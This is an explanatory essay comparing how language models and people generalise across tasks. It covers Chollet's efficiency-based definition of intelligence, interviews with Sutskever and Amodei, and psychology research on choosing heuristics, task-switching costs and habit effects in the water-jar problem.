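# Whether AI models can generalise across tasks and switch between strategies as people do

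## What it means to generalise across tasks

Generalisation means succeeding at cases or tasks that were not part of a learner's training or past experience. People do this constantly, as when they cook in a stranger's kitchen or learn a board game from a friend's hurried explanation. According to one long-standing account in psychology, they do it by choosing among many heuristics, simple rules that use part of the available information and work well in some situations but not in others. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also handle a wide range of tasks, including many they were not individually trained on. Researchers disagree about whether this is the same ability that people have, a weaker form of it, or something else that produces similar answers.

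People disagree about whether AI models can generalise partly because the word covers at least four abilities. A system can be excellent at one and poor at another because of how developers build it.

### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts the numbers, called weights, that set these strengths. In the first stage, pre-training, the network learns to predict a very large body of text piece by piece, and after each poor prediction an algorithm changes the weights slightly to make the next one better. Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, reports that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised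 chips.

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, usually comes later. The model produces answers and is rewarded for those that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct sum or code that passes its tests. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever described the simplest version to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever*. In this version, the model may take thousands of steps before it proposes a solution, and it learns nothing until then. The solution's grade is then used as the training signal for every step that led to it.

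A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still adapt while people use it. In-context learning means picking up a task from the instructions and examples in the prompt. For example, a model shown three words in a made-up code can often encode a fourth. In extended reasoning, the model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. The Report illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until it drowns. A model without extended reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then gave each clue a strained reading to make it fit. A model with extended reasoning wrote out the case for a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and answered "coffee bean".

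Researchers call such systems statistical because they learn regularities in data. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) contrast them with rule-based programs, which reason from explicit knowledge, and with systems that store past cases and answer by similarity. Statistical learning classically assumes that a model will be used on data that resemble its training data. When the two differ, which is called a distribution shift, theory offers no general guarantee. In the paper's summary, people generalise well from a few examples and tolerate such shifts, while statistical systems excel at learning from large and complicated data. This comparison is broad, since it groups language models with much simpler classifiers.

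### Four abilities under one name

A hotel cook who has practised sixty dishes can make any of them on request, but may be lost when a guest asks for a sixty-first. Language models can also do many trained tasks, across more subjects than any one person could study. By late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models scored over 90% on undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law. Such breadth is useful, but it need not involve any new task. The Report calls the models' capabilities "jagged", because the same systems that do well on hard benchmarks fail at some basic tasks.

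Generalising across tasks is different from coping with distribution shift, where the inputs change but the task stays the same. Someone who learned to drive in a dry summer has the same task in November, but with wet leaves on the road and other cars' headlights in the mirror. A driver who had only memorised what the road looks like in July would struggle.

Generalising across tasks can also mean learning a new task from little experience. People who have never played a particular card game can usually play it sensibly after three or four hands. They have played other card games, which helps them learn the new one with so little practice. Psychologists call the effect of learning one task on performance in another "transfer", which is "near" if the tasks are alike and "far" if they are not.

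The remaining ability is strategy selection, which means choosing, from the methods one already has, the one that suits the present problem. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of taking a hot cake out of the oven without mittens, when the only objects available are a balloon, a saucepan lid, a chef's hat and a beach towel. A person who goes by association reaches for the lid or the hat because they belong in kitchens, while a person who considers what mittens do takes the towel. Most adults can use either method, but to choose the right one they have to notice that association will not work here.

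Gjerde and colleagues gave twenty problems of this kind to 100 people in Britain and to two OpenAI models. People chose correctly about 86% of the time. The better model, GPT-4o, scored about 12 percentage points lower when it had to answer outright, but reached 85% when the prompt told it to evaluate each object separately before choosing. This doesn't show that the model already had the right method and had failed to select it, because the instruction also gave it more steps in which to compute. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models have long since replaced it.

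The same paper sorts tests of generalisation into kinds that roughly match these abilities. New examples of a familiar task test whether a model can tolerate changed inputs. Tasks with an entirely new structure test whether it can learn new tasks, and problems where the obvious association leads to the wrong answer, like the hot cake, test how it chooses a method. Much confusion in this field comes from using a test of one ability to draw conclusions about another.

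### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task reveals little about a machine's intelligence, because its makers can produce that skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a human champion must have used a general capacity for learning to become one, but a chess program can play well without any such capacity.

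His main example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days. It also played a restricted version of the game, with only 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the test differs from the practice. This definition can distinguish between learners with equal test scores. Suppose two learners take up a new card game. Learner A stores every hand with its winning play, and when it meets a new hand, it copies the play from the most similar stored one. After two million hands, it wins 80% of its test games. Learner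 B works out from fifty hands which cards are worth saving, and also wins 80%. If the rules then change so that the lowest card takes the trick instead of the highest, A's stored plays hurt its play until it is given two million new hands, while B plays well again after thirty more.

Chollet put this into a formula. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

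and the full version averages over tasks and over possible courses of practice, and weights each task by how much one values it. He measured the terms by the lengths of computer programs. If H(s) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s, and H(s|t) the length of the shortest program that produces s when given t, then

generalisation difficulty = H(test solution | training solution) ÷ H(test solution)

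where the test solution is the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test, and the training solution is the shortest one that does perfectly in practice. The ratio is the share of the work still left to do after mastering the practice material. The version that enters the intelligence formula also makes allowance for whatever the system contained before training. Priors are the share of the test solution that the system supplied from the start. Experience is the relevant and new information that practice offered, added up step by step and divided by the length of the solution. A slow learner runs up a larger total, because practice has to offer it the same information repeatedly before it sticks.

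A learner can fit its training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones, as a small example from Chollet shows. Suppose a learner sees two labelled numbers, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The rule "true if above zero" is short and fits both, but it fails on −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both numbers and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right. Handling new cases can therefore take a longer program than fitting the training examples does.

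In a made-up example, both card players have a skill of 0.8, a difficulty of 0.5 and priors of 0.1, while experience is 0.9 for B and 3.9 for A. B's result is 0.4 ÷ 1.0, or 0.4, and A's is 0.4 ÷ 4.0, or 0.1. By this definition, B is four times as intelligent as A, although their scores are equal.

Nobody can calculate the formula's values for a real model, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program. The formula is better read as demanding advice on how to design tests. Chollet distinguished tasks that are new to the system from tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, since an engineer who knows the task in advance can solve it and build in the answer. A fair test needs tasks that are new to both, which is the principle behind his ARC puzzles.

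He also made clear that he was not offering the "one true" definition of intelligence, and others have questioned his. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of general AI, warns that his definition may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. That warning applies more to the puzzles than to the definition, which doesn't mention any. Whether or not efficient learning counts as intelligence, it is close to what we want to know when we ask whether models cope with new tasks as people do.

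### Does breadth of training suffice?

The best-known recent claim that models generalise poorly comes from Ilya Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI before founding Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why systems with such high test scores had done so little for the economy. In one of his examples, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when told about the second, it brings back the first.

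Sutskever explained this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem ever set, generate variations and train on them all. He suspected that companies also choose their reinforcement learning tasks with the published tests in mind, which would raise scores without improving much else.

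The two students differ in the same way as learners A and B, and this comparison also describes a difference in efficiency without explaining it. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours, Sutskever answered that such people have "it".

Sutskever argued that evolution does not fully explain why people learn quickly. He accepted that it had prepared people for sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in ten hours partly because human vision is already good enough for driving by the age of five. But people also learn mathematics and coding efficiently and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concluded that people probably just have better machine learning, that is, a better general method of learning rather than more inherited knowledge.

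The argument is only partly convincing. Chollet, drawing on developmental psychology, lists a sense of small numbers and of elementary geometry among people's innate abilities, and mathematics can build on both. Coding ability is harder to explain by innate knowledge. Sutskever offered no measurements and declined to describe the learning principle he had in mind, saying that not all ideas in the field can be discussed freely.

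Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believes that broad training produces general ability. In *Dario Amodei*, an interview from early 2026, Patel pressed him on why companies build so many training tasks, even for particular office software, if models can learn on the fly. Amodei answered that the aim is not to cover every skill. He cited early pre-training, in which OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly to other kinds of text. Generalisation began, he said, when GPT-2 learned from a broad range of web text. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 would continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression, without having seen "that exact thing before". He expected reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as it expanded from competition mathematics to code and then to many other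 tasks.

The house-price example is a recollection rather than an experiment, and the model may have learned from the many price lists on the web. Sutskever's remark that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on its pre-training data applies here. Each man's company also depends on his being right. Sutskever's was raising money for new research methods, while Amodei's was selling models built by scaling, which means increasing parameters, data and computation while keeping the method much the same.

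Amodei and Sutskever disagree less than their slogans suggest. Amodei conceded that models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any person encounters, and that this is a puzzle, but he guessed that it does not matter. Because a network starts from random weights and a brain does not, he placed pre-training somewhere between evolution and a lifetime's learning. He compared quick human learning to what a trained model does within its prompt. Sutskever, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), predicted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would still make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

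Counting the words a model has read therefore can't show whether Sutskever or Amodei is right. A better test would give a person and a trained model the same instructions for a task new to both, and count the attempts each needs to become competent. If Sutskever is right, the person should need far fewer attempts and keep that lead as models grow, and training a model on one kind of task should help it with similar tasks but do little for very different ones. If Amodei is right, the lead should shrink as models train on a wider variety of other tasks, and practice on problems that a program can grade should also improve work that no program can grade, such as writing a novel. Interpreting either result would require a record of what the developers had trained on in the meantime, because a better score on a supposedly new kind of puzzle means much less if the model has already practised on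 many like it.

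## How people choose among heuristics

Psychologists have studied how people choose between methods, as in the hot cake problem, since the 1970s. Most of their studies use decisions simple enough that the researchers can list every method a person might plausibly use. Psychologists agree that people decide differently when the problem changes, but disagree about whether people switch methods or adjust the one they were already using.

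### The adaptive toolbox

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues call a person's collection of heuristics the "adaptive toolbox". In their view, people have a set of simple procedures rather than a single one for every decision, and each specifies where to look for information, when to stop looking and how to decide with what they have found.

The best-known tool is take-the-best. *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models* (Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, 2013) illustrates it with a buyer predicting which of two used cars will last longer. The three cues are mileage, engine sound and accident history, and their importance is 4, 3 and 2 respectively. Car A has low mileage, but its engine rattles and it has been in an accident. Car B has high mileage, a quiet engine and no accidents.

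A buyer who uses take-the-best checks the cues in order of importance and stops at the first one that tells the cars apart. Here that is mileage, the most important cue, so the buyer picks A. Another buyer, who uses the weighted-additive strategy, adds up the weights of all the cues in each car's favour. A scores 4 and B scores 3 + 2 = 5, so this buyer picks B.

Neither method is better in general. If the weights were 4, 2 and 1, the two lower cues together could never outweigh the highest, so both methods would always pick the same car and the adding would be unnecessary. Psychologists call cues like these noncompensatory, because good values on the lesser cues can't make up for a bad value on a more important one. With weights of 4, 3 and 2 they can, so a buyer who stops at the mileage will sometimes choose the worse car. Gigerenzer's group therefore studies which heuristics work in which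 environments.

A heuristic can beat a method that uses all the information. Such a method needs a weight for each cue, which people have to estimate from past cases. When there are few cases, chance strongly affects these estimates, and a method that uses every cue accumulates the errors in all of them. Researchers have found that simple rules do well for this reason in forecasting the weather, investments and sporting events, as Dundon, Colas and colleagues note in *Decision heuristics in contexts integrating action selection and execution* (2023).

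But knowing which heuristics people have doesn't explain how they pick the right one. Our two buyers bought different cars, so to predict a third buyer's choice, we'd need to know which method that buyer will use.

### Trading effort against accuracy

On one account, people weigh the effort a strategy takes against the quality of the choices it leads to. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) measured effort by counting the elementary steps in each strategy, such as reading a value, comparing two values or adding them. Weighted adding took an average of 28 steps for two options with two attributes each, and 400 for eight options with eight attributes each.

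They measured accuracy on a scale where choosing at random scores 0 and weighted adding scores 1:

relative accuracy = (value of the strategy's choice − value of a random choice) ÷ (value of weighted adding's choice − value of a random choice)

If the best option is worth 800, a random pick is worth 500 on average, and a heuristic leads to an option worth 740, the heuristic's relative accuracy is 240 ÷ 300, or 0.8.

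Payne and his co-authors simulated ten strategies on 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions. When the attributes were about equally important, ignoring the weights and adding the raw values reached 89% of full accuracy with about half the steps. When importance was uneven, choosing the option that was best on the most important attribute worked better, reaching 90% with about 40% of the steps. Some heuristics did reasonably well until the researchers removed options that were clearly inferior to another one, and then did very badly. No heuristic did well in every condition, so a person who wanted good choices for little work would have to switch between them.

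Time limits changed the ranking further. With a limit of 50 steps, the accuracy of weighted adding fell from 1.0 to 0.2 in one environment, because it evaluates one option fully before going on to the next and often ran out of steps before reaching them all. Elimination by aspects held up much better because it considers every option at the start. A person using it discards every option that falls below some cutoff on the most important attribute, then does the same with the next attribute, until one option is left. Its accuracy fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and under the tightest limit it was the most accurate strategy in three of the four environments.

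Payne and colleagues tested whether people behave this way by asking sixteen students at Duke University to choose among gambles. Each problem had four gambles, each with four possible outcomes that paid between one cent and $9.99. The gambles in a problem all shared the same four probabilities, which were fairly even in half the problems and very uneven in the rest. The students made 40 choices in random order, half of them with a 15-second limit, and at the end they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

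The probabilities and payoffs were hidden in boxes on a screen, and each box opened only while the mouse pointer was inside it. This let the researchers record what each student looked at, in what order and for how long. A student who adds up a gamble's payoffs moves from box to box within that gamble, while a student who compares all gambles on the most likely outcome moves across gambles. The researchers summarised these moves in an index that runs from +1 (all within gambles) to −1 (all across gambles). They then repeated the experiment with ten other students and a longer time limit of 25 seconds.

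| | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 16 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Boxes opened per choice | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| Search index | −0.22 | −0.28 | no clear change | no clear change |

The researchers suggested from this that people respond to time pressure in stages. They first work faster, then concentrate on the most important information, and change strategy only when that isn't enough. This sequence is plausible, but the evidence for the last stage is weak. The search index changed by only 0.06 under the 15-second limit, narrowly missing the usual standard of statistical significance, and the finding that it didn't change under the 25-second limit is based on ten people.

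The evenness of the probabilities had a much larger effect. When they were uneven, the index fell from −0.12 to −0.37 in the first experiment and from 0.12 to −0.13 in the second. This is better evidence for strategy selection than the effects of time pressure, because uneven probabilities change only how accurate each heuristic is, not how many steps it takes. The students seem to have noticed that the payoffs of unlikely outcomes hardly mattered, and changed how they searched from one problem to the next.

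Later research supports the general picture. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, report a consensus that people under time pressure take in less information, take it in faster and compare options attribute by attribute. Their own work found similar changes in two-player games, where people under pressure also reasoned more simply about their opponents. However, in *When time is money*, a study where delay cost money, people generally adjusted but sometimes failed to.

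Weighing effort against accuracy is itself a decision that takes effort, so people would need a strategy for choosing their strategy, and then another for choosing that one. *The importance of learning when making inferences* (2008) raises this objection to the theory and answers it by replacing deliberate weighing with learning.

### Learning which strategy pays

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn to choose strategies in much the same way as they learn to choose restaurants. The name stands for "strategy selection learning". A person has an expectancy for each strategy, a number that reflects how well they expect it to do, and chooses among strategies in proportion:

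probability of choosing a strategy = its expectancy ÷ the sum of all expectancies

Experience then changes the expectancies. In the simplest version, the payoff from each decision adds to the expectancy of the strategy that produced it. Suppose two strategies each start with an expectancy of 10, and a person uses each ten times. One wins nine times and the other seven, and each win has a payoff of one unit. Their expectancies are now 19 and 17, so the person will choose the better strategy with probability 19 ÷ 36, or 53%.

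That is a slight preference after twenty decisions, and its size depends on the strategies' starting values. If both had started at 1, they would now be at 10 and 8, and the better one would have a 56% chance of being chosen. A high starting value acts like a long memory of earlier experience, so new results outweigh it only slowly.

The same arithmetic makes people slow to change their habits. Suppose that after a long run one strategy has a score of 100 and the other has 20, so the person uses the second 17% of the time. The environment then changes, and the second strategy now succeeds nine times in ten while the first succeeds five times in ten. After ten more uses of each, the scores are 105 and 29, and the person still picks the second strategy only 22% of the time, even though it is now the better one.

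People behave somewhat like this. *The importance of learning when making inferences* uses the theory to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, people did not know at the start which strategy would succeed, and the reanalysis attributes their final behaviour to learning during the experiment. In the other, people adapted only slowly when the environment changed, as the theory predicts.

Rieskamp and Otto's experiment shows that feedback can strongly affect which strategy people use. Participants made 168 choices between two options, each described by six yes-or-no cues, and learned after each choice whether they had picked the better one. The researchers set the right answers so that take-the-best succeeded for twenty people and weighted adding succeeded for another twenty. Scheibehenne and colleagues reanalysed the last 48 choices and estimated that the first group used take-the-best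 about 71% of the time and the second group about 10%.

This kind of learning avoids the regress because people don't have to deliberate about which strategy to use. But the expectancies reflect only how well each strategy has worked on average. Someone who meets two kinds of problem in random order, each suited to a different strategy, would learn a compromise between the two strategies and apply it to both kinds of problem.

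### Predicting what will work on this problem

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and their co-authors developed an account, called rational metareasoning, in which people learn more than averages. According to *Model-Based Strategy Selection Learning* (2015), people learn to predict from a problem's features how accurate each strategy will be and how long it will take. They then choose the strategy with the highest value of

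predicted reward − cost of a second × predicted number of seconds

Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points and each second spent deciding subtracts 0.2. Take-the-best takes two seconds and weighted adding takes eight. Take-the-best is right 90% of the time when one cue dominates, but only 60% of the time when the cues are nearly equal. Weighted adding is right 95% of the time in both cases.

| | Take-the-best | Weighted adding |
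|---|---|---|
| One cue dominates | 9.0 − 0.4 = 8.6 | 9.5 − 1.6 = 7.9 |
| Cues nearly equal | 6.0 − 0.4 = 5.6 | 9.5 − 1.6 = 7.9 |

If both kinds of problem are equally common, weighted adding is better on average, and a person who knows only the averages can average at most 7.9 points per problem. A person who looks at the cues first and switches strategy to suit each problem averages 8.25. If each second instead took a whole point off the score, take-the-best would be the better choice for both kinds, so the same formula also covers time pressure.

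The accounts therefore make different predictions about mixed sets of problems. *When to use which heuristic* reports that strategy selection learning can explain how people adapt when all the problems are of the same type, while metareasoning can also explain how they switch strategies from one problem to the next. In a 2014 paper, Griffiths and his colleagues used metareasoning to choose among computer programs for sorting lists, and it outperformed existing methods. They then tested it on people, who quickly learned to choose suitable strategies in a way that fitted the theory and contradicted earlier ones. The people who proposed the theory produced these results, but the point about mixed problems doesn't depend on the results. It also applies to AI models, since a test with only one kind of problem can't show whether a model chooses a method for each problem or has settled on the one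 that usually works.

The formula subtracts seconds from points, so it works only if people can compare rewards and costs on a single scale. Critics doubt that they can, arguing that people use heuristics because calculating values is too demanding. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that people may use value to choose a strategy even when that strategy doesn't involve valuing the options. Values may also guide people while they learn what to do, but play no part when they later decide.

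Metareasoning also depends on noticing the right features. A buyer who never notices that the cues differ in importance can't use that difference to choose a method. To study how people find such features, Xie and Moss (2025), in *Task representation and individual differences affect strategy selection and problem-solving performance*, repeated an older experiment with 144 participants. The task was to match a target length by adding and subtracting sticks. Suppose the sticks measure 2, 8 and 19 and the target is 15. One can start below the target with the 8 and add, or start above it with the 19 and subtract. Here subtracting works, because 19 − 2 − 2 = 15, while adding 2s to the 8 goes from 14 to 16.

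People tend to start with the stick closest to the target, the 19 in this example. The researchers designed the practice problems so that this led to the right strategy 80% of the time for some people and 50% for others. They also varied whether one strategy solved 70% of the problems or each solved half. As in the original experiment, people relied on closeness at first and tended to stop when it didn't help. They came to prefer the strategy that succeeded more often, and changed their approach more when nothing was working well.

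According to the theory behind the experiment, people build new strategies after they notice new features, so they aren't limited to the strategies they already have. Xie and Moss found support for many of its predictions but thought that other theories might explain some details better. The theory is less exact than its rivals because nobody has yet turned it into a working computational model. It is still the most interesting of the theories for unfamiliar tasks, since a person who meets a new problem may have no suitable strategy.

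### One process with an adjustable threshold

All these accounts assume that people have several strategies. Michael Lee and Tarrah Cummins in 2004, and Ben Newell in 2005, proposed instead that people use a single process, taking in evidence piece by piece until one option is far enough ahead. The lead required changes from one situation to another.

In the car example, suppose that the buyer considers the cues in order of importance and stops when one car's lead reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 4, the mileage puts A ahead by 4, so the buyer stops and chooses A. With a threshold of 5, the buyer continues. The engine cuts A's lead to 1, and the accident history puts B ahead by 1. No cues remain, so the buyer chooses B. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 therefore changes the buyer's choice from that of take-the-best to that of weighted adding.

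The gambling experiments fit this account fairly well too. If people lower their threshold when time is short, they will open fewer boxes and spend a larger share of their time on the most important information. They may also seem less likely to add everything up. An observer could describe this as a switch of strategy, although the person has only settled for less evidence.

The threshold account still has to explain how people select. If they require a lead of 4 in one situation and 5 in another, something must set that number. They might weigh effort against accuracy, learn from payoffs or predict what the problem needs, just as they might when choosing among tools. The two accounts disagree about whether people select a threshold or a tool, but a good theory of how they select could be compatible with either.

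### What formal comparisons have found

Researchers compare such theories by calculating how probable people's actual choices are under each one. The ratio of two such probabilities, called a Bayes factor, counts against theories that could have fitted almost any choices. This matters because researchers can always make a toolbox theory fit one more choice by adding another tool, a problem Scheibehenne and colleagues call "strategy sprawl".

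Suppose a person who never makes a slip faces ten problems where take-the-best and weighted adding lead to different choices, and she follows take-the-best all ten times. Under the theory that she only ever uses take-the-best, this sequence has a probability of 1. The toolbox theory allows any mixture of the two strategies, and if every mixture is equally likely beforehand, the sequence has a probability of 1/11. The evidence therefore favours the simpler theory by 11 to 1. But if she chooses even once as weighted adding would, her choices are impossible under the simpler theory, and only the toolbox theory can account for them. Real people do make slips, so Scheibehenne and colleagues allowed for some random choices, which makes the results less extreme.

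They applied this to the last 48 choices of each person in Rieskamp and Otto's experiment. Among the twenty people whose feedback favoured take-the-best, a mixture of take-the-best and weighted adding described sixteen better than take-the-best alone. Among the twenty whose feedback favoured weighted adding, weighted adding alone described fourteen better than the mixture did. Describing most people's choices did not require a third strategy, which counts the cues on each side without weighting them.

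When the researchers analysed each group as a whole, the data favoured the toolbox over the single strategy by more than a million to one. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because a theory that everyone uses the same strategy fails as soon as a few people clearly don't. Much of that figure therefore reflects differences between people, and it is little help in judging how often any one person switches.

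The same method worked on quite different tasks. In one, people learned to predict how fast a wildfire spreads from the speed of the wind. Fires spread fast in very low and very high winds and slowly in between, and for some participants the colour of the display showed which half of the curve applied. The results for eight of these 24 people clearly favoured a separate simple rule for each colour. Most of the others had ignored the colour and learned the whole curve as one more complicated rule, even though switching between two simple rules would have worked.

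Children and adolescents may also mix strategies. Researchers asked 805 of them which way a balance scale would tip. Younger children mostly looked only at the weights, while older ones increasingly multiplied each weight by its distance from the centre. For many teenagers, a mixture of that correct rule and a cruder one fitted their answers better than either rule alone, as if they had learned the better rule without giving up the old one. But the cruder rule leads to guessing on 15 of the 25 problems, so it's hard to distinguish from a better rule applied carelessly.

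None of these comparisons included the threshold account. The single strategies that lost to the toolbox were fixed, and one with an adjustable setting might have done better. Scheibehenne and colleagues did test a different rival model, in which people choose by recalling similar past cases. The toolbox described 16 of 20 people in one group and 19 of 20 in the other better than this model did. But Rieskamp and Otto's feedback had encouraged people to use exactly the two strategies in that toolbox, as the researchers acknowledge. The toolbox model also estimated only how often each person used each strategy, not when they would switch, so its success doesn't favour any account of selection over the others.

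The two accounts are hard to separate because each can reproduce the other's predictions. The threshold account matches take-the-best with a low threshold and weighted adding with a high one, while a toolbox can include a separate strategy for every threshold. The experiment by Dundon and colleagues shows how closely the accounts can overlap. Fifty-three people steered a boat to a dock with one of two cursors, each able to move in only three directions. They could choose the cursor that pointed most nearly at the dock, or plan the zigzag route each would have to take. Both methods led to the same cursor, but they differed on which trials were close calls, and people respond more slowly to close calls.

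The researchers used these delays to classify 14 people as users of the simple rule and 19 as planners. The other 20 fitted neither description. The planners had a higher threshold, meaning that they needed more evidence before they chose. The toolbox theory predicts this, since planning takes in more information than comparing two angles, but so does the single-process theory, since people who demand more evidence have to look beyond the angles.

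Records of what people look at may be more useful than their choices. If car A has both low mileage and a quiet engine, the buyer with a threshold of 5 stops after two cues, because A already leads by 7. The same buyer needed all three cues to choose between the original cars. A buyer using take-the-best would have stopped after one cue both times, and a buyer who adds everything up would have checked all three both times. If people's stopping points follow the strength of the evidence in this way, a toolbox can match them only by adding another tool, which the Bayes factor will penalise.

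## How well people switch and transfer, in behaviour and in the brain

People who know which method a problem requires still have to stop using the previous one. Psychologists measure how hard this is by having people switch between tasks so easy that they rarely make mistakes. Any delay then comes mostly from the switch.

### The cost of switching

In 1995 Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell showed people a letter and a digit together, such as G7, in one of four squares on a screen. People had to say whether the digit was odd or even when the pair was in an upper square, and whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant when it was in a lower one. The pairs moved clockwise one square at a time, so people did the digit task twice and then the letter task twice, and could see when the next change was due. They were still slower and less accurate right after a change than when they repeated a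 task, a difference called the switch cost. *Control and Interference in Task Switching*, a 2010 review by Kiesel, Steinhauser and colleagues, describes the switch cost as highly robust. It appears even when people choose for themselves which task to do next.

Rogers and Monsell varied the pause between one answer and the next pair. Longer pauses reduced the slowdown from switching tasks but did not eliminate it, and they helped only when the pause stayed the same length for a whole block of trials. If the slowdown shrank only because the old task faded from people's minds, longer pauses would have helped even when their length varied. Rogers and Monsell therefore concluded that people were actively preparing for the next task, and that irregular pauses disrupted this preparation.

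Preparing for a switch reduces the slowdown and errors it causes, but the size of the reduction depends on the tasks. *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching?* cites an experiment by Lenartowicz and colleagues in which increasing preparation time from 350 to 1,250 milliseconds reduced the slowdown from 78 to 53 milliseconds, about a third. In *Preparatory Switches of Auditory Spatial and Non-Spatial Attention Among Simultaneous Voices*, people switched from a voice in one ear to a voice in the other, and preparation reduced the slowdown by 40% and the extra errors by 62%. Switching still impairs performance somewhat even when people have ten seconds to prepare.

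Psychologists disagree about where this remainder comes from. *Task switching* (2003), a shorter review, attributes the whole cost partly to the time people need to set up the new task and partly to interference from the old task, which stays active. Lenartowicz's experiment offers a hint that the old task matters. On some trials, people saw the signal for a task but did not have to do it. When they then switched to the other task, longer preparation reduced the cost from 75 to 25 milliseconds, so it seems easier for people to leave a task they have only prepared for than one they have just done. But the researchers did not test this difference statistically.

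De Jong (2000) suggested instead that people prepare fully on some trials and not at all on others. Suppose an unprepared switch adds 200 milliseconds to the response time and a prepared one adds nothing. Someone who prepares on half the trials would be slowed by 100 milliseconds on average, the same as someone who always half prepares. This model fitted Rogers and Monsell's data well. But in a later experiment, paying people to be fast hardly increased the share of trials on which they prepared, so laziness can't fully explain why people fail to prepare. The model also treats people as fully prepared whenever a task repeats, which is doubtful because people are slower on repeats in a block that mixes two tasks than in a block with only one. Psychologists call this difference the mixing cost.

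Part of the switch cost may come from repeated digits or keys rather than from switching tasks. People answer faster when the same digit or key comes up again, which sometimes happens when a task repeats. Schmidt and Liefooghe (2016), in *Feature Integration and Task Switching*, used digit and letter tasks like Rogers and Monsell's and found that the cost shrank once they controlled for such repetitions. Hazeltine (2024), in *What are we measuring when we measure task switch costs?*, writes that researchers don't agree on what counts as a task switch.

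Switching between two ways of doing the same task, which is closer to strategy selection, also takes extra time. In *Practice and Preparation Time Facilitate System-Switching in Perceptual Categorization*, people alternated between two systems for categorising what they saw. After one session, switching slowed them by an average of 168 milliseconds, and time to prepare made no clear difference to this delay, though it did for people who had practised for a second session.

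A delay of this size would hardly matter in everyday life. But people often don't know when they should switch, and in nearly all these experiments the researchers told them which task to do or made it obvious. The results therefore measure how quickly people can switch once they know they should.

### When a method becomes a habit

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jars. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) describes a version in which jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it into A once and into C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The next few problems have different numbers but the same solution. Later problems include some with an easier solution and one where the practised formula fails.

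| Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Target | Result of B − A − 2C | Easier solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |

About 83% of Luchins's practised group kept using the long formula on problems like the one with a target of 20. Almost nobody in the control group, which had skipped the practice, used it. 64% of the practised group failed to solve the problem with a target of 25, compared with 5% of the control group.

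The 64% is better evidence that people are inflexible than the more famous 83%. Using the long formula to get 20 units takes only two extra pourings, while looking for a shorter method takes effort and might turn up nothing. If people weigh effort against accuracy, as Payne and his co-authors proposed, sticking with a formula that works is fairly sensible. With a target of 25, the formula doesn't work, and people who had practised it failed to see a subtraction that nearly everyone else found.

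Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, found that more practice with the formula made people do worse afterwards. This fits Rieskamp and Otto's theory of strategy selection learning. In an early follow-up, partly reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, the author calls most attempts to prevent or weaken the habit of using the formula quite ineffective.

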